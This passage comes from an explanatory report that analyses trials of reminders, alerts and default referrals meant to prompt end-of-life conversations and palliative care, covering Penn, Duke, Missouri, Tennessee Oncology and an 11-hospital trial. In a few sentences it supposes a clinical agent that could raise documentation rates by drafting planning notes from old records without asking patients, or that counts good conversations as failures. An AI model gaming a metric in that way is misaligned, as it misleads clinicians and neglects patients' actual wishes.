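Among flagged patients, the rate fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, and the adjusted result was not statistically significant (P = .06). The published table is inconsistent about the number of unflagged patients. It gives the rate as 9 of 70 in the control group and 22 of 347 with the reminders, but its rows on intensive care and death in the hospital list 50 and 261 unflagged patients, and only those numbers add up to the totals. Using them, the rate among unflagged patients fell from 18% to 8.4%, so most of the raw decrease was among patients whose doctors had received no flag.

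The adjusted estimates show the opposite, a larger effect in flagged patients. The odds ratio was 0.37 for flagged patients, 0.84 for unflagged patients and 0.25 for all patients. An overall effect normally lies between the effects in the two subgroups. This one does not, so the estimates probably depend heavily on how the researchers built the statistical model. The reminders may have reduced late chemotherapy, but this trial is weak evidence that they did.

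The trial also does not rule out that the reminders affected the other outcomes. For death in the hospital, the 95% interval ran from 30% lower odds to odds four times as high, so the data are compatible with either a benefit or a harm.

The trial did not measure patients' mood or quality of life. Its data also can't show whether chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life fell because patients understood their prognosis and chose to stop, which would be a success, or because their doctors became more pessimistic and offered less, which might not be.

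### The effect on spending

*Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (Patel, Heintz and colleagues, 2024) compared the cost of care in the last 180 days of life for 1,187 patients in the first trial who died by December 2020. Average spending was $378 a day in the reminder group and $450 in the control group. After adjustment, spending was $75 a day lower in the reminder group (95% interval $14 to $136), or $13,747 per patient. Most of the difference came from systemic therapy, and some from outpatient visits and other treatment such as radiation. Spending on hospital, long-term and hospice care did not clearly differ between the groups.

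Patel and colleagues describe all 1,187 patients as high-risk. An earlier conference abstract, *End-of-life spending analysis of randomized trial of machine learning nudges* (Parikh, Chen and colleagues), divides them into 957 in the reminder group and 230 in the control group. The 40-week analysis, which covered all deaths with data, had almost the same numbers, 957 and 231, but the model had flagged only 877 of those patients. The spending study therefore almost certainly included about 300 patients whom the model had not flagged.

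Extra conversations can explain only a small part of the savings. In the reminder group, 39% of patients had a recorded conversation before they died, compared with 32.6% in the control group, according to *End-of-Life Healthcare Spending*, a commentary by Vanderbilt physician Brittany Gatta for the American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine. For the additional 6.4% of patients to account for the whole average saving of $75 a day, spending on each of them would have had to fall by nearly $1,200 a day, but average spending in the control group was only $450 a day.

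Ravi Parikh, who worked on both trials and the spending study, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the savings were much larger than he had expected from the change in late chemotherapy. They also appeared whether or not a patient had a recorded conversation. He thought the reminders might have influenced doctors' decisions without leading to a recorded conversation, but he also said the pandemic could account for some of the difference.

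### Whether the prediction mattered

Each clinician in the first trial received the prediction, the comparison with colleagues and the text message together, so the trial measured their combined effect and cannot isolate how much the prediction contributed.

The results for unflagged patients suggest that much of the effect did not depend on individual flags. Clinicians recorded conversations at 0.9% of these patients' visits in the control period and 3.0% with the reminders. The adjusted odds of a conversation doubled, only slightly less than the increase for flagged patients. In total, clinicians recorded 1,262 conversations during the reminder period, compared with about 360 expected at the control rates. Nearly 60% of the extra conversations were with unflagged patients.

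Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians became used to thinking about mortality risk and began doing so for other patients too, which would mean the predictions had an indirect effect. A simpler explanation is that the emails counted conversations with all patients, so a clinician who wanted to catch up with colleagues' totals could talk to any patient, flagged or not. Conversations may also have become more common for reasons unrelated to the reminders, and the trial cannot separate these explanations.

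Parikh told Penn LDI that the benefit lay "less with machine learning/AI specifically" than with directing an expensive intervention at the right patients. A simpler rule might work as well as a model for choosing those patients. A trial could test this by sending the same texts about patients whom doctors had picked by cancer stage, or even at random.

A later trial at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, which Manz helped lead, used a simpler rule to choose patients. The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* describes 1,051 patients who were starting treatments associated with a poor prognosis. Within 60 days, 10.7% of patients in the control group had a recorded conversation, compared with 16.7% when clinicians received an email reminder and 17.3% when the patient also received a letter and questionnaire. Only the increase to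 17.3% was statistically significant. The results are not directly comparable with Penn's because the reminders and clinics were different, but they suggest that reminders can have some effect without a mortality prediction model.

Many other kinds of reminders also increase documentation. In *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, Poco, Shah and Malhotra (2026) reviewed 51 studies of prompts to clinicians, regardless of how the hospitals chose patients. In the randomized trials, the prompts roughly doubled the odds of a documented discussion. Programs that added training, record templates or messages to patients had larger effects than prompts alone. The reviewers rated none of the randomized trials as having a low risk of bias. Only 5 of the 19 studies that measured palliative care consultations or referrals found an increase.

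### The second trial

After the first trial, Penn made the reminders part of usual care. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* (Takvorian, Bekelman and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned trial to test whether additional messages would help. The trial excluded clinicians who treated only leukemia or bone marrow transplant patients, because the model performed poorly for those patients.

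*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%, enrolled between September 2021 and March 2022. All of their clinicians received reminders. The study used a factorial design, which tests two additions separately and together. The researchers randomized which teams of clinicians received weekly comparisons with their peers and, separately, which patients received a three-question survey before their visit. The survey was meant to get patients thinking about a conversation, and their clinicians could see the answers.

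| Added to the usual reminders | Patients with a recorded conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 11.5% |
| Patient survey | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

Neither addition had a noticeable effect alone. Together they raised the share of patients with a conversation by 2.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about a quarter. The published effect of 1.55 measures how much more the two additions did together than their separate effects would predict, though it is easy to misread as a 55% increase in conversations. It was only just statistically significant (P = .049).

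In every group, more than 80% of the patients had no recorded conversation in six months, although the model had flagged all of them. In the first trial, clinicians had recorded conversations at 13.5% of flagged visits, and a rate per patient over six months would normally be higher than a rate per visit. One reason the rate was not higher may be that the flagged patients were less ill than those in the first trial. Their median predicted risk was about 19%, compared with about 35% in the first trial, and only 17% of them died during the study. Clinicians may also have stopped paying attention to messages they had been receiving for two years. Every group received the reminders, so we cannot tell from this trial whether they were still working.

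The additions did not clearly change referrals to palliative care, which stayed at about 8% in every group. They also did not clearly change aggressive care at the end of life, which the researchers defined as late chemotherapy, a hospital stay in the last 30 days or entry into hospice in the last three days.

The survey is some of the little evidence from Penn about what patients wanted. About half of the 2,267 patients assigned the survey answered it. Of these, 88% wanted "all the details" from their care team, and 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. These general answers don't show whether someone would want another round of chemotherapy two weeks before death, and patients who did not answer may have felt differently. Still, the answers make it hard to count every reduction in treatment as a success. In a good conversation with a patient who wants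 everything done, the clinician would record that wish, and treatment might then continue. An agent whose objective is to reduce late chemotherapy would count that conversation as a failure.

### When clinicians do not respond

With the reminders, 3,255 of 3,765 flagged visits in the first trial led to no recorded conversation. Not responding to a reminder is a form of override, as it was at Stanford, and it leaves no record of the reason.

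Some of this silence probably reflected disagreement. *Oncologist Perceptions of Algorithm-Based Nudges to Prompt Early Serious Illness Communication*, a 2022 interview study with 25 clinicians from the first trial, found that they considered the model less reliable for some cancers than for others. But they also complained about the frequency and tone of the texts, which are unrelated to whether a particular patient needed a conversation.

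Clinicians also recorded fewer conversations as a clinic session went on. Kolla, Chen and Parikh (2023), in *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology*, examined 55,367 return visits from the period of the first trial, including visits by unflagged patients. The share with a recorded conversation fell from 2.1% to 1.5% over the morning and from 1.2% to 0.9% over the afternoon. The odds fell by about 9% with each hour of a session, after adjustment for the patient's age, the type and stage of cancer, and whether the clinician had received a reminder. Clinics may schedule patients at different hours according to differences that the adjustment missed. Still, a patient's need for a conversation is unlikely to depend much on appointment time, so fatigue and delays are a plausible explanation.

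In other cases, the clinician had the conversation but did not document it in the designated section of the record. When the Dana-Farber researchers used software to search the free text of clinicians' notes, they found about twice as many conversations as in that section.

A clinical agent that learned from clinicians' responses would need to distinguish these cases. If it counted every unanswered reminder as a rejected prediction, it could learn that patients with late appointments have less need to talk. If it treated silence as permission to contact patients, it would sometimes contact those whose doctors had decided against the conversation. Asking for a reason would help, but it would add another message for clinicians who already thought they received too many.

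## Duke and Missouri: alerts to hospital doctors

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina and the University of Missouri's health system used machine learning to alert staff to inpatients who were likely to die. A cancer doctor at Penn might see a flagged patient again in a few weeks, but a doctor on a hospital ward may have only a few days with one. Doctors who received alerts at Duke recorded more conversations, though it is less certain that more patients had one. Missouri found no meaningful benefit and withdrew its system after 16 months.

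### Duke's randomized trial

*Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that ran from September 2021 to December 2022 and covered 314 high-risk patients. The team randomized 70 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients on the medical wards. Half received an email and a page when a model gave one of their patients a high risk of death within 30 days and six months. The message recommended having an advance care planning conversation and recording it in a note.

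Randomizing doctors instead of patients was sensible, because a doctor who gets an alert about one patient may start thinking about other patients too, as Penn's clinicians seem to have done. But patients of the same doctor tend to get similar care, so 314 patients provide less information than if each had been randomized separately.

The main outcome was whether the randomized doctor wrote a planning note. The team also counted notes by any clinician. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the share of patients whose planning notes came only from other clinicians.

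| Patients with a planning note | Alerts (176 patients) | Control (138 patients) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the randomized doctor | 34.7% | 19.6% | +15.1 points |
| Only by another clinician | 18.1% | 23.2% | −5.1 points |
| By anyone | 52.8% | 42.8% | +10.0 points |

The increase in the doctors' own notes was statistically significant (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.16 to 3.59), but the increase in notes by anyone was not (odds ratio 1.31, 95% interval 0.81 to 2.13).

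An alert can change who writes the note without changing whether the patient gets one. Suppose a social worker would have talked with a patient about his wishes on Wednesday, but an alert leads the attending physician to have the conversation on Tuesday. The social worker sees the note and moves on to someone else. The main outcome rises by one patient, but the number of patients with a note stays the same. The change may still be worthwhile, since the conversation came sooner and a doctor can say more about prognosis, but the benefit is smaller than if the patient would otherwise have had no conversation.

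Based on the raw percentages, about a third of the doctors' increase was of this kind. The share is closer to half when based on the published odds ratios, which are smaller than the raw percentages imply. Both figures are imprecise, because the interval for notes by anyone is wide enough that the alerts may have produced no additional patients with a note, or many.

### The cancer ward

Duke had earlier tried alerts on its ward for patients with solid tumors. In *Machine Learning for Targeted Advance Care Planning in Cancer Patients*, Patel, Mara and colleagues (2024) compared 88 high-risk patients admitted between January and October 2019, before the alerts, with 77 admitted between September 2020 and August 2021. The model ran within 24 hours of admission, using the patient's record from the past year and what the emergency department had measured, ordered and given. Its developers had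 trained it on all adult admissions to three Duke hospitals but not validated it on cancer patients specifically.

The model predicted the risk of death in the hospital, within 30 days, and within six months, and the team set several thresholds for flagging patients. For 30-day death, the lowest threshold was a 25% risk. At that threshold, the model flagged half of the patients who died within 30 days, and 29% of flagged patients died. When the team used the highest threshold, a 94% risk, the share of flagged patients who died rose to 84%, but the model flagged fewer than 2% of those who died.

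A quality improvement specialist checked that each flagged patient was still on the ward and then emailed the attending physician, the nurse manager, case managers, a pharmacist and the staff who review medical documentation. The email gave each of them separate instructions. Clinicians who thought a conversation would be inappropriate were supposed to reply saying so. Penn's text messages didn't give clinicians this way to refuse openly.

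| | Before (88 patients) | After (77 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning note | 2.3% | 80.5% |
| Changed to a do-not-resuscitate order | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Discharged to hospice | 29.5% | 37.7% |
| Died in the hospital | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Intensive care after the first day | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Median stay | 3.9 days | 4.7 days |

Only the change in notes was statistically significant, but the study had so few patients that it could easily have missed a real change in care. A rough 95% interval for the change in hospice discharges runs from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 23.

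This design is much weaker than the trial's, because anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the results. Eleven months passed between them, including the first months of the pandemic, and some of the attending physicians were different. The later group also included only patients for whom the specialist had sent an email, which left out anyone who went home before one was sent. The earlier group had no such filter, so it probably included more patients whose stays were too short for a planning note.

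The trial's control group shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Even without alerts, someone wrote a planning note for 42.8% of those patients. They were on different wards, but 42.8% is so far above 2.3% that note-writing had probably become more common across the hospital. Duke had also sent alerts on its general medicine service before the trial, so some doctors in the control group may already have been used to writing the notes.

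### More notes, but the same care

Clinicians on the cancer ward seem to have been having these conversations already before the alerts. In that period, 24 of the 88 patients changed to a do-not-resuscitate order and 26 went to hospice, decisions that doctors normally discuss with the patient or family, yet only two patients had a planning note. Even palliative care specialists, whose work consists largely of these discussions, had notes for only two of their 49 patients.

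The explanation is probably that the study counted notes in a dedicated tab of the electronic record or with particular text markers, and the emails encouraged clinicians to use these markers. Some of the increase from 2.3% to 80.5% must therefore be conversations that would have happened anyway and were now easier to find. Making them easier to find has some value, because if a patient gets worse at night, a doctor who has never met her can look up what she wanted. But the benefit depends on someone reading the note and acting on it.

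Patel and colleagues suggest that care may also have stayed the same because staff held the conversations badly, too quickly, or too late to affect decisions. Lateness is plausible, because 48% of the patients in the later group died within 30 days of discharge. The study also did not measure quality of life or whether patients received the care they wanted. If doctors were already following most patients' wishes, treatment may have needed little change.

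A hospital in St. Louis had a similar result. In *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, Chi, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 537 patients and found that a documented discussion of goals was about five times as likely after alerts began, relative to matched controls. Patel and colleagues report that more patients there also moved to less aggressive resuscitation orders, but that length of stay, readmissions, emergency visits and deaths within 30 days did not change.

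If a clinical agent could draft planning notes from old records, it could raise the documentation rate to 100% without anyone asking a patient a question. Documentation is still a tempting objective because the agent can count it immediately.

### Responses to the alerts over time

For the first three and a half months, every alert on the cancer ward led to a planning note. The share of alerts that led to a note then fell gradually, to 44.4% in August 2021. There were only about seven alerts a month, so the figure for any single month is unreliable, but the downward trend lasted for most of the year. No major change in staff explained it.

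Patel and colleagues point to notification fatigue and clinicians losing trust in the model after seeing it make mistakes. These alerts alone are unlikely to have tired the doctors, since the team sent only 84 in almost a year to a ward where 32 attending physicians took turns, an average of fewer than three each. The doctors may have been tired of alerts in general, or the project may have lost its novelty.

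Fatigue is a more natural explanation for the low response to a set of primary care alerts that Duke researchers studied. Ma, Lowe and colleagues (2023), in *Provider Interaction With an Electronic Health Record Notification to Identify Eligible Patients*, counted 17,047 notifications to 45 clinicians about 2,877 patients, or nearly 380 per clinician and about six per patient. The clinicians referred 10.1% of the patients to a research study on advance care planning, but a clinician could ignore the alert and still discuss such planning with the patient.

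Responses may also depend on the doctor. Patel, Acker and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Characteristics Associated With Advance Care Planning After a Machine Learning-Based Nudge*, used data from the randomized trial to examine whether doctors' training and practice patterns were linked to having a conversation after an alert. They call the analysis exploratory, and with 35 alerted doctors it could reliably detect only large differences.

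### Missouri's system

The University of Missouri's system used a random forest and alerted care teams when a patient's score passed 50%. Under Tsalatsanis and colleagues' formula, that threshold implies that missing a patient is as bad as sending an unneeded alert. Missouri introduced the alerts first in the medical intensive care unit, then throughout the hospital.

*A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* (2025) evaluates the system with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. The basic model is

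rate in week t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (t × after),

where t is the number of weeks since launch (negative before it) and "after" is 0 before launch and 1 afterward. The trend before launch is b, the sudden jump at launch is c, and the change in trend is d. This is better than comparing two averages, because a rate that was already rising will not look like an effect of the alerts. The Missouri study covered 16 weeks before launch and 43 weeks after, and compared patients who had an alert with those who did not.

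It tracked three main outcomes: documentation of advance directives (documents in which patients state their wishes or name someone to decide for them), palliative care consultations and do-not-resuscitate orders. Only documentation of advance directives improved. It had been falling steeply before launch and recovered immediately afterward. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because extending a steep 16-week fall gives very low predicted rates, and almost any recovery will look good by comparison. Documentation was also the only outcome that clearly changed on Duke's cancer ward.

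The model also discriminated substantially worse in use than it had in development. According to the evaluation, the failure may have been caused by poor model performance, the design of the alerts or problems in the wider hospital system. Each would need a different remedy. For example, a more accurate model would not help much if the palliative care team had no time for more patients. The study covered one hospital system and was not randomized, so it cannot determine which cause mattered most.

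### Why accuracy falls between development and use

Sometimes the model was never as accurate as it seemed. Developers usually test a model on patients whose data they kept out of training, on later patients from the same hospital, or on patients from elsewhere. *Validation is not enough* (2026) argues that each method estimates accuracy under conditions like those in the test data, and that those conditions rarely hold in real use. Timing is a common problem because a developer studying last year's admissions sees complete records, but on the day of an alert, staff may not yet have entered some of the diagnoses the model relies on.

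In other cases the model works at first and then drifts. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* attributes drift to changes in clinical practice, patients and information systems. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, discuss two forms of drift in connection with predicting deaths after surgery. In covariate shift, the inputs change, such as when a ward starts to admit older patients. In concept drift, the same inputs come to indicate a different risk, such as when a new drug lets people with a particular cancer live longer. Missouri's loss of accuracy could have come from drift, from an overly favorable test during development, or from both.

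### The Penn model in the pandemic

The model behind Penn's reminders to cancer doctors is a better-documented case. In an early version of their study, *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined 237,336 visits in 2019 and 2020. The model put the patient's risk of death at 10% or more in 35.0% of visits before the pandemic, but in 28.2% in the second half of 2020. Overall death rates were similar, so the patients did not appear to have become healthier. Before the pandemic, the model had flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days, but later it flagged only 42.3%.

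The researchers suspected that missing blood tests were the cause. The share of visits with no recent laboratory results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, as patients stayed at home and saw their doctors by video. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for visits without recent results and 14.0% for visits with them. A low score is reasonable in normal times, when patients without recent tests are often fairly well, but during the pandemic some of these patients were very ill and avoiding the clinic.

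This can explain only part of the fall in average predicted risk, which dropped 2.2 percentage points, from 13.2% to 11.0%. Moving 6.4% of visits from the group with an average risk of 14.0% to the group with 1.5% would lower the overall average by about 0.8 points. The rest must come from other changes in the data or in the patients.

The final version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), is more cautious than the early version, which concluded that performance "declined substantially". It still reports a large and lasting drop in the number of high-risk patients identified, but adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline.

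The two findings are compatible. If every score fell by a sixth, the AUC would stay the same and calibration might be only slightly worse, but some patients could fall below a fixed threshold and be missed. If a patient's score falls from 11% to 9%, for example, her doctor no longer gets a text message. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed that its doctors were getting fewer messages.

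### When the flags get worse but the AUC does not

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found a similar pattern in a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million patients. The score comes from a logistic regression that predicts either hospitalization or death within 90 days. Several offices treat the top tenth of patients as high-risk. Between 2017 and 2021, the AUC was stable, but the positive predictive value in the top tenth fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

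Most of that fall probably happened because the outcome became less common, not because the model got worse at ranking patients. The share of all patients who died or went into the hospital also fell by about a fifth, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The program kept flagging the top tenth of patients, and in both years that tenth included about 48% of those who died or went into the hospital. The lower rate would also explain why the drift did not improve when the researchers retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most.

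The change also affected which patients were counted in a measure of palliative care. The agency tracks the percentage of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, which stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. But among those who had a visit, the share who neither died nor entered the hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Some of the patients in this group may have needed palliative care anyway, since the score does not measure need.

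Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibrating a model for small, frequent shifts and retraining it on new data for large, lasting ones. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing how the model weighs its inputs. It usually leaves patients in the same order, so it would not help the veterans' program, which flags by rank. It could have raised Penn's scores overall, but it would not have singled out the sick patients without blood tests. Retraining on data from 2020 might have made the model treat a missing test as a weaker sign of low risk. But Penn's scores were already returning to normal by the end of that year, so a retrained model might soon have needed correcting in the other direction.

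## Referral unless the doctor objects: Tennessee Oncology and two hospital trials

A default referral goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, whereas Penn's reminders left the next step to the clinician. Two randomized trials tested default referrals, one at Tennessee Oncology, a network of clinics that treats about 37% of the state's cancer patients, and one in 11 hospitals. In both trials, 43.9% of patients in the default group saw a palliative care specialist, far more than under usual care. A third trial, in intensive care units, did not include referrals. Instead, doctors were asked to give a reason if they had not offered comfort-focused care. None of the three trials used machine learning to choose patients.

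### The score and the 48-hour rule

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, report on 562 patients at 15 Tennessee clinics between November 2022 and December 2023. All had stage III or IV lung cancer or a cancer of the digestive system other than bowel cancer. A headline in the medical news outlet Healio, *AI-driven algorithm yields ‘practical, scalable framework’ to increase palliative care use* (2024), suggests something sophisticated, but the program only added up points:

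- One point each for bone metastases, other distant metastases, pressure on the spinal cord, heart failure, dementia, and chronic lung or kidney disease.
- One point each for high distress, signs of depression and poor physical functioning.
- One point for being under 40 or over 70.
- Two points for every emergency visit and every hospital stay in the past 12 weeks.

Patients with stage III cancer needed two points to qualify, and those with stage IV needed one. Stage IV cancer has usually spread to distant parts of the body, which earns a point, so nearly every stage IV patient with a complete record would qualify.

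The score was meant to measure need for palliative care, not risk of death. In the article's supplement, Parikh and colleagues explain that the team started with national guidelines and dropped criteria it could not easily extract from the records, such as spiritual concerns and patients' understanding of their prognosis. It also dropped pain scores, because the nursing and palliative care teams did not find them reliable. Emergency visits and hospital stays, which are expensive, got double points partly because the practice had made "value-based" care, which aims for good results at reasonable cost, a priority.

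Even so, the patients the score identified were very sick. About 32% died within 24 weeks, close to the rate among flagged patients in Penn's first trial. Much of this mortality is due to the choice of advanced lung and digestive cancers, which are often fatal.

The referral took four steps:

1. Every Sunday, the program scored patients with appointments in the coming week.
2. A staff member checked each qualifying score against the chart and removed patients who had died, entered hospice or already had a palliative care visit booked.
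3. The patient's clinicians received a message in the record system that gave the reasons for the referral. If they agreed, they did not need to reply. If they objected, they had 48 hours to opt out, and the message asked them for a reason.
4. If nobody opted out, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit, within two weeks for scores above 8 and within four weeks for the rest.

Because of the staff member's check, the trial tested a corrected version of the score. An agent that sent the messages without that check would have offered palliative care to some patients by mistake, and might have tried to phone some who had died.

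### Visits, late chemotherapy and quality of life

Within 12 weeks, 130 of the 296 patients in the default clinics (43.9%) had completed a palliative care visit, compared with 22 of the 266 patients in the control clinics (8.3%). After adjustment, the odds of a visit were 8.9 times as high in the default clinics (95% interval 5.5 to 14.6). The researchers had expected 27% of control patients to have a visit. They probably lowered the control rate by excluding patients who already had a visit booked, since those patients' doctors had just referred them.

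The default also reduced differences in visit rates between cancers. In the control clinics, 17.2% of patients with digestive cancers had a visit, compared with 5.5% of those with lung cancer. In the default clinics, the rates were 46.2% and 43.3%. The score made little difference among patients who qualified, as 43.6% of those with three points or fewer had a visit and 44.9% of those with more.

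Late chemotherapy seemed to be less common in the default group. Of the 92 patients in that group who died within 24 weeks, 6 had received systemic therapy in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 in the control group. These numbers are so small that if two more patients in the default group had received late treatment, a simple test would give a P value of about .13, well short of statistical significance.

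The published statistics on late chemotherapy are also inconsistent. Parikh and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.7 and a P value of .05, but that interval would normally go with a P value of about .01. The raw counts give a P value of about .04 before adjusting for similar care among patients in the same clinic, so the reported P value is more believable than the interval. The default may have reduced late chemotherapy, but the evidence is borderline. Late entry into hospice did not clearly change.

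The same problem is worse for quality of life, which patients rated on a scale from 0 to 56. After 24 weeks, the change in the default group was 0.5 points less favorable than in the control group, with an interval of −0.8 to −0.2 and a P value of .68. But that interval excludes zero, which would imply a P value near .001. Only about 40 patients in each group answered at 24 weeks, and their scores varied widely, so a more realistic interval would be about −4 to +3. The survey could easily have missed a benefit or a harm. An additional analysis in the supplement shows a difference of a third of a point in the control group's favor at 12 weeks, with P < .001, although the article reports no significant differences in such analyses. That difference is too small for a patient to notice, and its interval is probably too narrow as well.

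The groups that answered the surveys were not comparable either. In the default clinics, the researchers surveyed only patients who had completed a palliative care visit, starting at that visit, while in the control clinics they surveyed a random sample, starting at enrollment. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that defaults lead to visits, but little evidence about whether these visits helped patients feel better.

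### Who stopped the referrals

Clinicians stopped 31 of the 296 referrals. A larger number, 99 of the remaining 265, ended because the patient did not agree to a visit. Parikh and colleagues describe these 99 patients as refusing, but a nurse phoning so many seriously ill people would normally fail to reach some of them. Of the 166 patients who agreed, at least 36 had no visit within 12 weeks.

The supplement prints the clinicians' written reasons, which makes this trial unusually informative about overrides. It lists 33 comments for the 31 refusals and does not explain the difference. They fall into five groups according to what they contain:

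| Content of the comment | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is doing well or has no active cancer | 11 | Seven years on a drug with no evidence of disease |
| The patient is in the hospital, or has other care in place or planned | 4 | Palliative care at home from another provider |
| The clinician wants to raise the subject first | 5 | Will discuss at the next visit |
| Something would make a call or visit difficult or unwelcome | 5 | The patient does not speak English |
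| A conclusion without a reason | 8 | "no not yet" |

The article has a different breakdown, with 12 cases in which the patient's symptoms or condition did not justify a referral, 7 in which there were barriers specific to the patient, and 7 in which the clinician thought it was too early.

The trial counted two comments as opt-outs even though they do not look like refusals. One begins "ok with me" and adds that the patient has some dementia, is doing well and may not see the need. Another begins "she can" and describes problems with transport. The clinicians may have meant to warn the nurse. A system that treats every reply as an objection will misread some of them.

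It would have been hard to predict from the record when clinicians would opt out. Patients whose clinicians opted out had an average score of 2.9, compared with 3.1 for the others, and the two groups were similar in age, diagnosis and stage. With only 31 opt-outs, this comparison could detect only large differences, but the similarity is consistent with the comments, which are mostly about things the score did not include.

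### When an override corrects a mistake and when it blocks care

Some of the comments clearly corrected the program. One patient had taken a targeted cancer drug for more than ten years and had no evidence of active disease. Another had responded completely to treatment before surgery and was no longer on therapy. The program had a record of both patients' advanced cancer diagnoses, but no information about how well they were doing. A call from a palliative care nurse might have led them to think the cancer was back.

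In other cases, the clinician described a removable obstacle. One patient was blind, lived in another town and depended on her son to drive her on his day off. The nurse's script offers such patients a video visit or a visit on the same day as their cancer appointment. An interpreter was the obvious solution for the patient who did not speak English. These patients might have needed support more than most, but because of the override, nobody asked them whether they wanted it.

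The same obstacle can be a good reason to decline when the patient gives it. The supplement lists six reasons that patients gave for declining, though the article mentions only four patients. One patient heard the offer and turned it down because they relied on relatives for lifts, did not want to burden them with another appointment and were uncomfortable with phone and video visits.

One clinician opted out for a patient in Kentucky, adding that the practice "does not get reimbursed appropriately" when a patient sees the cancer doctor and the palliative team on the same day. Yet the nurse's script offered same-day visits to patients who found it hard to travel. The comment concerns the clinic's income, not the patient's needs. A program trained on this opt-out might learn to classify patients who live far away as not needing palliative care.

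The comment about an angry man with an anxious wife is harder to judge. Their clinician thought a call would provoke them further, and knew the couple, so may have been right about that week. But distress is also a reason for palliative care, and the opt-out message offered no way to postpone the call for two weeks. The clinician who thought a patient would not want the service was guessing, and a phone call could have tested the guess. Most patients whom the nurse was allowed to call agreed.

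Each kind of comment needs a different response. A missing fact should go into the patient's record so that the program does not repeat the mistake. If a clinician wants to speak to the patient first, the referral should wait, and the clinician should get a reminder. If transport or language is the problem, someone should try to solve it. An agent cannot learn from an answer such as "not necessary at this time" until somebody asks for the reason.

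### Default consultations in 11 hospitals

*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial. Between 2016 and 2018, the trial enrolled patients aged 65 or older with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Hospitals in eight states switched to default consultations at randomly assigned times.

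Patients qualified by diagnosis and signs of severity. Lung patients, for example, qualified if they had been in the hospital twice in the past year or used oxygen. The researchers had planned to include everyone aged 45 or older, but Scott Halpern, who led the trial with Katherine Courtright, said on the GeriPal podcast that the palliative care teams balked at the number of patients. The researchers therefore set the minimum age at 65 based on how many patients the teams thought they could handle, not on the age at which people begin to need palliative care.

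At 2 p.m. on a patient's second day, the program created an order for a palliative care consultation and alerted the senior doctor, who had 24 hours to cancel it. Patients and families could also decline. The main analysis included the 24,065 hospital stays that lasted at least 72 hours.

| | Default order | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Had a consultation | 43.9% | 16.6% |
| Average time from admission to consultation | 3.4 days | 4.6 days |
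| Died in the hospital | 4.7% | 4.2% |

The adjusted odds of being discharged with hospice care, at home or elsewhere, were 1.30 times as high (95% interval 1.07 to 1.57), and the odds of being discharged with a do-not-resuscitate order were 1.40 times as high (1.21 to 1.63). The trial found no clear difference in in-hospital deaths. These results are stronger evidence than Tennessee's because the trial was much larger, but it did not measure whether the changes matched what patients wanted.

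The main outcome, length of hospital stay, did not fall. The medians were 4.9 and 5 days, according to *Chart of the Day* from CHIBE, a behavioral economics center at Penn. Halpern told Smith and Widera that the team had chosen length of stay because hospitals paid for palliative care believing that it shortened stays. He and Courtright have sworn never to use length of stay as a main outcome again.

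A second analysis estimated that median stay was 9.6% shorter for the 27.3% of patients who would have had a consultation only because of the default order. The method uses the random timing of the switch to avoid directly comparing patients who got a consultation with those who did not, since the two groups may differ in other ways. However, the overall reduction was only about 0.5%. If it came entirely from 27.3% of patients, their stays would be roughly 2% shorter. Medians don't average exactly this way, but the gap suggests that the 9.6% depends heavily on the statistical model. The method also assumes that the order affected length of stay only through consultations, although the alert may have led some doctors to discuss a patient's wishes themselves.

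Doctors cancelled 9.6% of the default orders. According to Healio's *Default palliative care orders help more patients with COPD receive consultation* (2024), 53.1% of the cancellations were made because the patient had no palliative care needs at the time. Many more orders, 45.4%, were neither cancelled nor completed, according to Courtright's *Electronic Nudges and Pragmatic Trials to Improve Hospital Palliative Care Delivery* (2023). Some patients died or went home first, and the palliative care teams did not have time for others.

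The hospitals could add palliative care staff but did not have to. Few did, and the increases often did not last. When the teams could not see everybody, they chose among patients in their usual ways. These varied, and the researchers did not record them systematically. Tennessee Oncology avoided this problem by making sure in advance that its palliative care team had room, though the team needed to see only about 100 extra patients. In the hospitals, a default order put a patient in a queue, and a specialist still decided whom to see first, much as at Mayo Clinic.

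### Asking for a prognosis or a reason in intensive care

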